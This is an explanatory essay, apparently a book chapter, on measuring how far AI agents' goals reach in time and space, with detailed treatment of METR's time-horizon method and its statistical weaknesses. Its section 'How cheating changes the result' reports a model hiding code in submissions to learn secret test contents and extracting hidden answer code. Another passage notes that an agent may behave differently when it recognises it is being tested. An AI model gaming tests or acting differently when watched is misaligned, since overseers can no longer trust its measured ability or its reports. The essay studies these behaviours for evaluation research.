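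The most useful result for measuring distance is a theorem about intermediate outcomes. If an agent's actions can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, then its MEG for tomorrow's state is at least as high as its MEG for next week's. Investigators therefore don't have to wait years for signs of a distant goal, but a high score for tomorrow is no evidence that the goal stops there. For later dates the score can only stay level or fall, and a fall suggests that the agent isn't aiming that far ahead. A level score is ambiguous. Containers at the port on Friday usually lead to bicycles in the shops in November, so an agent with either goal would behave the same way. To find out which goal the agent has, the investigator has to break the link between the two outcomes, for instance by having the shops cancel their orders.

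One of their experiments shows how a goal can look narrower than it is. In a 4-by-10 grid, they expanded the goal from one square to as many as four and studied agents that behaved optimally. These agents went to the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal covering only those squares predicted their behaviour better than their actual goal did. Similarly, a delivery agent that would accept any of six ports but always uses the closest would look as if its goal were to reach that one port.

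MEG is also zero for any outcome that the agent's actions can't affect. This is stricter than goal scope, since the chess player hoping for a checkmate that requires pieces he has lost would score zero for that goal, however hard he tried.

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) offers a definition that is easier to compute. A policy counts as goal-directed if it is close to optimal for many sparse reward functions, which give a reward in only a few states. Xu and Rivera tested this definition in toy environments.

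### Effort relative to ability

An agent that is bad at a task can look as though it doesn't care. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, deal with this by comparing a model's results with what it could achieve if it made full use of its abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (full-ability result − random result)

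Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Choosing blocks at random gives 15 cm on average, the model's towers average 16 cm, and full use of its measuring skill would give 17 cm. Its score is (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5. A model that measures poorly can still score 1 if it makes full use of the skill it has.

It is difficult to determine how well a model would do if it used its full ability. To estimate this, the researchers broke each task into subtasks and tested the model on these separately. In the tower task, the model could measure a block any number of times, with a random error of about 10% each time. The researchers first asked it only to estimate a block's height and recorded its errors, then used those errors in 10,000 simulated attempts at the tower. In other tasks, the model had to build two towers of nearly equal height, and in some of these the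 environment replaced a fifth of the model's actions with random ones and inserted irrelevant Wikipedia passages.

They tested eight models in March and April 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash coming closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and started building instead. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. The models' ranking was similar across tasks, which suggests the score reflects something fairly general about each model.

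In a simple perturbation test, a tower of 15 blocks fell partway through, and the model could rebuild it or give up. The models' willingness to rebuild mostly matched their main scores, except among the Gemini models.

These models are now old, but the method still applies. It measures only how hard a model works towards the goal in its prompt, so it leaves out any goals that came from training. It also doesn't measure how far ahead a goal reaches, since a model could score 1 whether a task ends in five minutes or five years. An investigator could measure this by setting similar tasks whose results arrive after different delays and finding the delay at which the score drops.

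### The discount factor and the effective horizon

An agent may care about distant outcomes but care less the further away they are. The standard way to express this is the discount factor, γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies an outcome's value once for each step of delay. A reward of *r* that arrives after *n* steps is worth γⁿ × *r* now.

The weights for all future steps add up to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is called the effective horizon. With γ = 0.99, it is 100 steps. The half-life, the delay at which an outcome counts half as much as an immediate one, is ln 0.5 / ln 0.99, or about 69 steps. Outcomes beyond the effective horizon still count, since an outcome 100 steps away keeps 37% of its full weight and 37% of the total weight lies beyond that point.

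A step can be any length, so a discount factor shows how far ahead a goal reaches only if the step length is also known. If an agent acts every ten seconds, 100 steps take about 17 minutes and the half-life is under 12 minutes. If it acts once a day, the same γ gives a horizon of more than three months.

Many training algorithms contain a discount factor, γ, that the programmer chose, but the trained agent may discount future outcomes differently. *Math for AI safety* points out that an agent trained on a reward function often doesn't adopt that function as its goal, especially in unfamiliar settings, and the same could happen with γ. To measure the agent's goal scope, the investigator therefore has to estimate its discount factor from its choices.

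Human choices tend to fit a hyperbolic curve better than a constant γ. On this curve, a reward *r* after a delay *D* is worth *r*/(1 + *kD*), where a larger *k* means less patience. The value falls quickly at first and then more slowly. The curve's weights add up to infinity over an endless future, so it has no finite effective horizon, but a reward loses half its value at a delay of 1/*k*.

### Language models' choices between sooner and later

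Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked language models to choose between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, the researchers estimated the later amount at which the model was equally likely to choose either option. If that amount is $2,000, the delay halves the value of money. GPT-4o's answers fitted a hyperbolic curve closely and a constant discount factor γ poorly. Larger models fitted the hyperbolic curve better than smaller ones.

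They conclude that larger models put considerable weight on the future. The shape of the curve alone doesn't show this, because a hyperbolic curve can also be very steep. With *k* = 1 per month, $1,000 in five years would be worth about $16 now. Their main analysis also leaves out any model whose answers didn't produce a consistent curve.

Results conflict on how patient language models are. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) cites Goli and Singh (2024), who found language models less patient than people. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) found the opposite using a standard questionnaire of 27 choices. Claude and Gemini models both had discount rates of *k* = 0.0016 per day, compared with 0.013 for a human comparison group. At those rates, a reward loses half its value when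 delayed by 625 days for the models and 77 days for the people.

The patience disappeared when the researchers changed the later sum in each question until the model's answer flipped. The small model Qwen3-4B had a *k* of 0.0025 on the questionnaire, but the median from the flip points was 0.018, which is less patient than the human group. When it reasoned before answering, it chose $31 today over $620 in a week, and in one case its reasoning cited possible inflation as a reason for not waiting. A larger model in the same family, role-playing a heroin user, chose to wait 117 days for the same $54 it could have had at once.

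Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. In some versions, the money had to arrive within one, two or five years, so only the six-month option worked. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 chose it every time, while one version of Qwen3-4B chose it half the time because it mostly picked whichever option came first. Without a deadline, the order of the options also affected some stronger models. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the ten-year option every time when it came second and 23% of the time when it came first. The average of 62% mostly reflects this order effect rather than a mild preference for waiting. Claude Opus 4.7 chose the ten-year option more than 90% of the time in either order.

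*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) also found that most models' choices did not follow the expected pattern, in which a bigger premium makes waiting more attractive and a longer delay makes it less so. If a model's answers don't follow this pattern, a fitted *k* or γ doesn't measure how the model discounts delayed outcomes. An investigator should swap the order of the options and vary the amounts before reporting either number.

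Rios-Sialer and colleagues also examined the internal activations of a version of Qwen3-4B. The activations represented time horizons in order, from seconds to centuries, and adding a suitable vector to them multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4. These representations can therefore influence choices. But the model has to represent "centuries" to understand any prompt that mentions them, so finding the representation doesn't show that the model has a goal that far in the future.

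### Whether stated preferences predict action

Choosing an imaginary $1,000 has no consequences for a language model. The patience it expresses in such choices is relevant to the scope of its goals only if that patience carries over to what the model does when it can act.

Mazeika and colleagues tested part of this with open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. That is well above chance if there are many paintings, but the test compares one kind of answer with another, and the choices were hypothetical.

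*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) is more discouraging, as it reports a gap between models' stated preferences and their behaviour. The stated preferences were still very coherent, with rankings fitted to some of the seven models' choices predicting their other choices with 94% accuracy on average. *Mind the Gap* (2026) examines how the size of such gaps depends on how researchers ask the questions.

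Everitt and colleagues measured effort directly. Similarly, *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) measured choices by making twenty models carry out the tasks they picked. The models chose the short version of a task more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative. An investigator could adapt this design to measure how far ahead the delivery agent's goals reach by giving it a real budget to spend on faster lorries today or keep for problems next month.

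There is still little evidence on delay itself. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' stated preferences to predict their choices in games, and found the most consistent mismatch in how much money the models won for themselves. But the comparison covered only the last round of each game, when there was no future left to discount, so it can't show whether a model that states patient preferences will also act patiently.

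### Impatience or doubt

Even real choices can be consistent with both a short goal scope and an extremely long one. Suppose an agent takes 10 units now over 15 units in ten steps. If it is certain that the 15 will arrive, then 15 × γ¹⁰ must be less than 10, so γ is below about 0.96 and the effective horizon is no more than about 25 steps. But if it thinks the 15 has only a 50% chance of arriving, waiting has an expected value of 7.5, so it would take the 10 even if it did not discount the future at all (γ = 1).

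*Math for AI safety* describes the general problem behind this. The same behaviour fits many combinations of a goal and a set of beliefs, so nobody can recover both from behaviour alone without further assumptions. But if one is known, experiments can reveal the other. In the paper's example, an agent wants to cure a patient and must choose between two treatments. A hidden factor decides which treatment works, and the experimenter controls how likely that factor is. The probability at which the agent switches treatments shows how effective it thinks each one is.

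The same approach can separate impatience from doubt. The table compares an agent that has γ = 0.95 and trusts the payer completely with one that has γ = 1 and gives any later payment a 50% chance of arriving.

| Offer | Impatient agent | Doubtful agent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 now, or 15 in ten steps | Takes 10 (waiting is worth 9.0) | Takes 10 (waiting is worth 7.5) |
| 10 now, or 15 in one step | Waits (14.3) | Takes 10 (7.5) |
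| 10 now, or 15 in ten steps from a locked account that the agent can check | Takes 10 (9.0) | Waits (15) |
| 10 in ten steps, or 15 in twenty | Takes the 10 (6.0 against 5.4) | Takes the 15 (7.5 against 5) |

Changing the delay isn't always enough to tell agents apart. A third agent might have γ = 1 and believe that the payer has a 6.7% chance of disappearing at each step, which also gives a 50% chance of payment after ten steps. A constant risk per step is mathematically equivalent to a discount factor, so only changing how safe the payment is can distinguish this agent from the impatient one. The two make the same choices in every row except the one with the locked account.

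The investigator can also measure the doubt. Both options should arrive in ten steps: one is the payer's promise of 15, and the other is a lottery that pays 15 with a known probability. Because the delay is the same, γ drops out. If the agent is indifferent when the lottery's probability is 50%, it gives the payer's promise a 50% chance too. Suppose it also treats the promise as equal to 7 units now. Then 7 = 15 × 0.5 × γ¹⁰, which gives γ of about 0.993 and an effective horizon of roughly 145 steps. An investigator who assumed that the agent trusted the payer would get 0.927 and a horizon of 14 steps, a tenfold error. (Both calculations assume that 14 units are worth twice as much to the agent as 7, which needs its own check.)

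AI agents have other reasons to take the money now. An instance may expect the scaffold to shut it down before the ten steps are over, so the investigator should vary how long it can expect to run. It may also have a profitable use for 10 units today, in which case the investigator should prevent it from spending either payment until the end. An agent that recognises it is being tested may choose whatever it thinks the investigator wants to see, and adjusting the amounts will not fix this.

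### Distance in space

To measure how far a goal reaches in space, the investigator changes where the outcome happens and keeps the delay, the cost and the size of the effect the same. For the delivery agent, the investigator could measure distance from the warehouse, which is a fixed point. A language model answering questions in a chat has no obvious location to measure from.

Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between outcomes involving different numbers of lives in different countries. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. It also valued lives in Pakistan above those in China, and lives in China above those in the United States. This ordering doesn't follow distance from any obvious point, and the countries also differ in wealth, politics and what the training text contained about them. A test of distance should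 compare similar people in similar places and vary only how far away they are.

The delivery agent might be able to save an hour for its own lorry by delaying someone else's. If it accepts a delay of up to two hours at the next loading bay but up to forty hours at a foreign port, it seems to give an hour abroad a twentieth of the weight of an hour next door. As with time, the cause could instead be doubt, since the agent may think reports from the foreign port are unreliable. Giving it equally good live data from both places would test this. Limited ability can also look like a lack of interest in distant outcomes. In the experiments by Arghal and colleagues, the model chose worse moves when it was further from the goal square. Most of this effect went away once they allowed for the size of the grid and the number of walls, and distance mattered significantly only on the larger grids.

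An agent may also avoid delaying a foreign lorry because it follows a rule against causing harm, without trying to achieve anything abroad. Its response to a disturbance it did not cause is stronger evidence. If a foreign port loses the paperwork for the firm's containers and the agent starts replacing it without being asked, its goal reaches that port.

The railway strike used earlier is far away in both space and time, so an agent that ignores it could have a goal that is limited in either. The investigator can separate the two by pairing a foreign problem that is due tomorrow, such as a missing customs form, with a local one that is three weeks away, such as the closure of the warehouse gate for repairs. If the agent replaces the form and ignores the gate, its goal reaches far in space but not in time, like the honey bee's.

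## Measuring the length of task an agent can complete

An agent may pursue an outcome three weeks away without being able to do the work needed to reach it. The control run for the railway strike tested this ability for one obstacle. Measuring it more generally requires a scale that covers many kinds of task, and the most widely used one is the time a skilled person would take to complete a task. METR introduced this approach in March 2025 and uses it to calculate an agent's time horizon.

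### METR's procedure

METR first measures how long people take to complete its tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check whether an attempt has succeeded. METR pays contractors to do the tasks as quickly as possible, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adds that METR finds these contractors mainly through its staff's professional networks. They need a degree from a top-100 university or more than three years of relevant experience, and must pass a qualifying task.

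METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times people took in successful attempts. If three engineers finish a task in one, two and four hours, and a fourth gives up, the length is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, which is two hours. If too few people succeed, METR uses an expert's estimate instead. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that this was done for 29% of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, the version of the suite that METR introduced in January 2026.

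METR then puts the model in a scaffold, fixes obvious faults using a small practice set, and runs the agent on each task, usually six to eight times. A program marks each run as a pass or a fail, and reviewers check suspicious passes for cheating. The scaffold can affect the result. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, GPT-4o has a time horizon of 9.2 minutes under the old evaluation software and 6.0 minutes under its replacement, on the same tasks.

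The last step is to fit a curve to the results. METR (2026) sets out the formula in a research note on its modelling choices. With task lengths in base-2 logarithms, it is:

ln( *p* / (1 − *p*) ) = β × ( log₂ *h* − log₂ *t* )

Here *t* is the length of the task and *p* is the agent's probability of completing it, so *p*/(1 − *p*) is the odds of success. METR chooses the values of *h* and β that best fit the agent's passes and failures. When *t* equals *h*, the right-hand side is zero and the odds are even, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The logarithm of the odds falls by the slope β each time the task length doubles. The 80% time horizon is the length at which the odds are 4 to 1.

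Many of the tasks belong to families of up to 20 similar tasks, and an agent that can do one can often do the rest. METR therefore divides each task's weight by the square root of the size of its family, so a family of sixteen counts as much as four unrelated tasks. To get a 95% confidence interval, it redraws the families, tasks and runs at random many times and recalculates *h* for each draw.

### GPT-5 as a worked example

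*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) records that when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, METR put its time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%. These two points are enough to recover the whole curve relating success to task length. Going from 25 to 137 minutes takes log₂(137/25) = 2.454 doublings. Over that range the odds of success fall from 4 (at 80%) to 1 (at 50%), so their logarithm falls by ln 4 = 1.386. That is a fall of 1.386 / 2.454, or about 0.56, per doubling, so each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success by *e*^−0.56, or about 0.57.

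An eight-hour task is 1.81 doublings longer than 137 minutes. The logarithm of the odds is then −0.56 × 1.81 = −1.01, so the odds are 0.36 and the probability is 0.36 / 1.36, or about 27%.

| Task length | Doublings beyond 137 minutes | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes | −2.45 | 80% |
| 137 minutes | 0 | 50% |
| 8 hours | 1.81 | 27% |
| 40 hours | 4.13 | 9% |

The last row is an extrapolation, since even the later Time Horizon 1.1 suite has no task longer than 30 hours.

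The curve falls quite slowly. If GPT-5 had the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of human work, a 50% success rate at 137 minutes would imply only about 9% at eight hours. One reason its actual success rate falls more slowly is that tasks of the same length vary in how hard they are for an AI. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AI systems. All runs had the same result in 83% of system-task pairs, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. So if an agent fails a task at its 50% horizon, a second attempt probably has less than a 50% chance of success.

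Anyone who relies on an agent will probably care more about its horizon at a higher success rate. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Extending GPT-5's curve to 99% would give a horizon of about half a minute.

### What the time horizon leaves out

The time horizon measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes people, though it is often misread as how long an agent can work on its own. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent that finishes a two-hour task in twenty minutes still gets credit for two hours. The section on how long an agent keeps a goal covers actual running time.

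METR doesn't count a series of separate short tasks as one long task. It counts 1,000 maths problems that take an hour each as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. It treats a search through ten million words the same way, because many people or copies of a model could share the work. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals another problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

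By this rule, the length of the bicycle exporter's job depends on how many free slots the port has. If there are plenty, booking forty containers is a task of a few minutes done forty times. If slots are so scarce that moving container 17 means rebooking containers 18 and 19, which then miss their lorries, the job can't be split so easily and is much longer.

METR chooses the tasks, so the time horizon is evidence about capability reach but not about goal scope. An agent with a 12-hour horizon may have no goal beyond the current conversation, and one with a ten-minute horizon could pursue a goal years away if the work were simple, as with the solicitor's letter to a child. The time horizon is also an incomplete measure of capability reach. It doesn't cover distance in space, and it measures how long a person would work on a task, not how long the outcome takes to arrive. Eight hours of debugging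 may only affect a test that runs the same afternoon.

A lack of effort can also shorten an agent's measured time horizon, because METR can only count what the agent does when it runs. Everitt and colleagues found that most of the models they tested didn't make full use of their abilities.

METR's contractors lack the background knowledge that an employee would have, so METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, rather than someone who already knows the project. The tasks are also tidy: METR rates each one on sixteen kinds of "messiness", and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives the average as 3.2 out of 16, with no task above 8. METR found that agents did worse on its messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when METR judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

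### From minutes to the limits of the test

The first version of METR's chart, from March 2025, showed the time horizon of the best models doubling about every seven months since 2019. With the January 2026 task suite, METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days (interval 107 to 161) for models released since 2023. GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose from about 138 minutes to 214 (interval 117 to 480), mostly because METR had changed the tasks.

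In January 2026, when the longest time horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, Ajeya Cotra of METR predicted that the record would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, so Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast was much too low. She didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, because the interval around it ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

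In a progress report for February, METR (2026) described the suite as nearly saturated, meaning the best agents could do almost everything in it. In May it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A month later it tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to find an upper limit on the model's abilities, but METR (2026) reported that the tasks weren't hard enough to find one.

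METR's November 2026 update uses a new suite. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that models are quickly getting better at the skills used in AI research, and that these skills are becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, and that the new suite includes tasks that are more open-ended and tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite. The earlier horizons of GPT-5 and Opus 4.6 are therefore useful for understanding the method but of little use for judging current agents.

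Progress has been less impressive on work that requires judgment. In one of the new tasks, models had to design evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. One possible reason, according to Newsroom America, is that developers can train models by trial and error on code and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, but such training is much harder when success is ill-defined or slow to appear, as in choosing a research direction.

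METR had seen signs of this earlier in the year, when it gave Mythos 5 an open-ended research task and the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. To assess the next version, Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with a staff member. It added a few tests of its own, including a research report and a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. That contest also contributed to a favourable result for Mythos 5.2, which METR (2026) considers substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. METR still thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development.

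This unevenness matters for long-term goals. Someone with a ten-year goal has to decide what to work on and judge whether it is going well, often long before any results can confirm the choice. An agent might reliably complete a week-long programming task because tests show whether each step worked, yet make little progress in a week on a project without such feedback.

### How cheating changes the result

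METR counts an agent as cheating if it exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with its standard scaffold. In one case it hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what was in a secret set of tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

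A hypothetical example shows why this makes the time horizon so uncertain. An agent attempts ten 16-hour tasks. It honestly completes four, honestly fails one, and cheats on the other five. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 90% if it counts as success, and 80% if the investigator excludes those five tasks. The table shows these rates converted into time horizons using a slope of 0.56, alongside METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol.

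| Treatment of cheating | Success rate in the example | 50% horizon in the example | GPT-5.6 Sol, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 4 out of 10 | 10 hours | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) |
| Left out | 4 out of 5 | 89 hours | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| Success | 9 out of 10 | 243 hours | Over 270 hours |

The upper bound of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five working years. It is so high because excluding attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

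METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which gives 11.3 hours. This probably underestimates what the model could do, because it might have completed some of the tasks honestly if it hadn't cheated. Leaving out the tasks where it cheated assumes it would have done as well on them as on the rest. If it cheats mainly when a task is hard to complete honestly, that assumption is too generous, and the best estimate lies between the two results.

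METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded from OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. The time horizon therefore had little influence on METR's judgment in this case. METR also noted that the wording of the prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

The cheating is useful evidence about the agent's goals. An agent that steals the expected answer behaves as if its goal were to pass the test rather than to write working software, much as the delivery agent might care about forty confirmations rather than forty containers. Marking the run as a failure gives a more cautious measure of ability, but the investigator should still record what the agent did.

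### A few tasks can move the estimate by hours

Only 31 of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 take people eight hours or more, and METR had human timings for five of those. The results for the strongest models therefore depend on a small number of tasks, most of which have estimated lengths.

In METR's research note, leaving out the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the suite, cut Opus 4.6's time horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from a few machine-learning research tasks. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one that Opus 4.5 had always failed. When METR asked, Anthropic said it had not trained the model on the public tasks. METR attributes the drop to Opus 4.6 being particularly good at this kind of task, which involves making a program or model perform as well as possible.

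The shape of the curve can also produce odd results. METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. This made its record strictly better, but its 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The formula assigns almost no probability to failure on a very easy task, so even a few such failures flatten the fitted curve, which then drops to 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures made the curve steeper, which lowered the 50% horizon but almost doubled the 80% horizon, to more than two hours.

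The human times are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four. The times for the longest tasks are especially likely to be overestimates, since a task can rank among the longest because the people timed on it happened to be slow. One rough correction for this lowers the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

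In response to these problems, METR says that its published intervals are already very wide and that reasonable changes to the analysis generally leave the estimates inside them. Most of the changes lower the 50% horizons of recent models, and many raise their 80% horizons. METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any part of the statistical analysis.

*WeirdML Time Horizons* supports that view. It applies METR's approach to a different set of machine-learning tasks and estimates a time horizon of 37.7 hours for Opus 4.6, about three times METR's figure. For GPT-5 it estimates 14.5 hours, about four times the 214 minutes in Time Horizon 1.1. So even within one broad field, saying that an agent has a 12-hour time horizon doesn't mean much without naming the task suite.

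### Whether longer tasks are harder for an AI

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's data. They estimated each task's difficulty from which AI systems succeeded at it, then fitted a flexible curve (a spline) relating difficulty to human time.

The curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A 25-minute task in the suite is barely harder for an AI than a 3-minute one. Improving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than improving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

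Nguyen and Fithian's model also predicted results on unfamiliar task families better than METR's formula on all twelve measures they used. METR had tried splines in its March note and found no improvement, but it fitted a separate spline to each AI system. Nguyen and Fithian used one shape for all systems. Most of the gain was for systems from around the time of GPT-4, with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates fall outside METR's published intervals. The methods give nearly the same estimates for the strongest systems.

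So the flat region mostly affects the history of the chart, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute its exponential trend. Their result is more worrying for the future, because nothing guarantees that difficulty will keep rising steadily beyond 30 hours, where METR is now adding tasks. If a 100-hour task turns out to be about as hard for an AI as a 40-hour one, a small improvement could make the time horizon jump from 40 hours to 100. METR's formula wouldn't reveal this, so Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing a plot of difficulty against human time with every new suite.

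They also calculated a score for each system's general ability, in units not directly based on human time. After rescaling, this score matched METR's time horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than their own improved time horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good guide to how AI ability has grown, but a weaker guide to the exact length of task an AI can handle, and so to capability reach, which needs the units to be right.

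### The trend is firmer than the values

An error that multiplies all the human times by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time. If every task really takes people 2.3 times as long as METR estimates, an improvement from two hours to four becomes one from 4.6 hours to 9.2, which is still one doubling.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much errors in the human times could change METR's results. METR treats each human time as exact, while ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in those times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were much less stable. If the human times were all too long or all too short by as much as two people's times typically differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This is a sensitivity test, and there is no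 evidence that METR's times are all wrong by that much.

Failed human attempts have a more definite effect. In the earlier example, three engineers took one, two and four hours, and the fourth gave up. If the fourth would have finished after eight hours, the geometric mean of all four times is 2.8 hours instead of 2. Accounting for failed attempts in METR's data raises the time horizons by 28% to 47%. METR's correction for noisy times lowers them, and METR also thinks its times are probably too long because the contractors lack context. These adjustments may partly cancel out, but nobody has combined them into a single estimate.

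The doubling time would be wrong if the error grew or shrank with the length of the task. This could happen if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger engineers, who would finish them faster than the people timed on easy tasks would have. The long tasks would then look too short, and METR would underestimate how fast time horizons are growing. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this with the public data and asked METR for the information needed.

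### Applying the method to real work

Time horizons may be much shorter on real work than on METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared projected 80% time horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. They came from converting the models' scores on a general index of AI ability into METR's units, and this conversion may explain part of the gap. But one would expect a large gap because METR's tasks are tidy and scored automatically, and METR warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an AI can do eight hours of an experienced employee's work.

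The bicycle exporter would therefore learn more from timing its own staff. It could collect scheduling jobs that take an experienced clerk between five minutes and two days, run the delivery agent on them several times in a copy of the booking system, and have someone check whether the containers would have arrived. It should include jobs with missing paperwork and contradictory emails as often as its clerks encounter them.

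Before fitting a curve, the firm should check that the agent succeeds less often on jobs that take people longer. Nguyen and Fithian note that this relationship is strong for METR's software tasks, but that METR found it weak for video-understanding tasks. A clerk may spend two hours on a job because the port keeps putting her on hold, but that might not make the job harder for an AI. If the agent's failures have little to do with how long the clerks took, a time horizon would have no clear meaning, and the firm should instead report success rates for each kind of job.

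## Measuring how long an agent keeps a goal

Each job in the exporter's trial starts with a fresh instruction. In normal use, the firm tells its delivery agent on Monday what has to happen by Friday and may not mention it again, so it also matters how long the agent keeps the goal. Running time, memory and pursuit of the goal need separate measurements. The agent might run for nine hours before anyone steps in, and a note it saved on Monday might stay readable for years. But by Tuesday afternoon it might have stopped working towards the Friday deadline, even though it is still running and the note is still there.

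### How long agents run unattended

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long turns last in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, it asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell to about 42 minutes. Nearly all percentiles below the 99th stayed almost the same, so the median alone would not have shown this change.

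The rise in turn length was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that better models weren't the only cause, and that users were also learning to trust the agent with bigger tasks. New users let Claude Code act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users who had run 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Turn length therefore depends partly on the user. It also depends on the model's speed, since a faster model finishes the same work sooner. When a user interrupts, which experienced users do in about 9% of turns, the recorded time is a lower limit on how long the agent would have kept going.

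The 2,000 sessions of the compiler project showed that a goal can outlast a short turn. An agent can also run for a long time without pursuing anything. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each got $300, a computer and the instruction to make as much money as possible, and ran for 72 hours. None earned any revenue, and almost all chose to sleep for most of that time. One, Muse, slept for more than 40 hours straight.

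Sleeping can be the right choice. If the delivery agent has booked every lorry by Monday evening, it may have nothing to do until Wednesday. The investigator should check whether it left useful work undone, and whether it wakes up and responds when a lorry breaks down.

### What survives in memory

An agent's memory faces several kinds of interruption, and each puts different information at risk.

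| Event | What usually survives | What can be lost |
|---|---|---|
| The context window fills up and the scaffold drops the oldest text | Recent work, plus any instructions the scaffold keeps permanently at the top | Monday's instruction, if it arrived as an ordinary message |
| The scaffold replaces earlier text with a summary | Whatever the summary mentions | Details such as "by Friday" |
| A new session starts | Files and databases | Anything the agent never wrote down |
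| The provider replaces the model | Files, and the context if the session continues | Habits and goals that came from the old model's training |

A goal that survives one summary may not survive many. Suppose each summary keeps the goal intact with probability 0.95, independently of the others, and the scaffold writes each new summary from the previous one, so that a lost detail never comes back. The chance that the goal is still intact after *n* summaries is then 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below half at the 14th summary, to 48.8%. An agent that summarises its context twice a day would write 14 summaries in a week. For the goal to have a 90% chance of surviving all 14, each summary would need to keep it intact with probability of about 0.9925.

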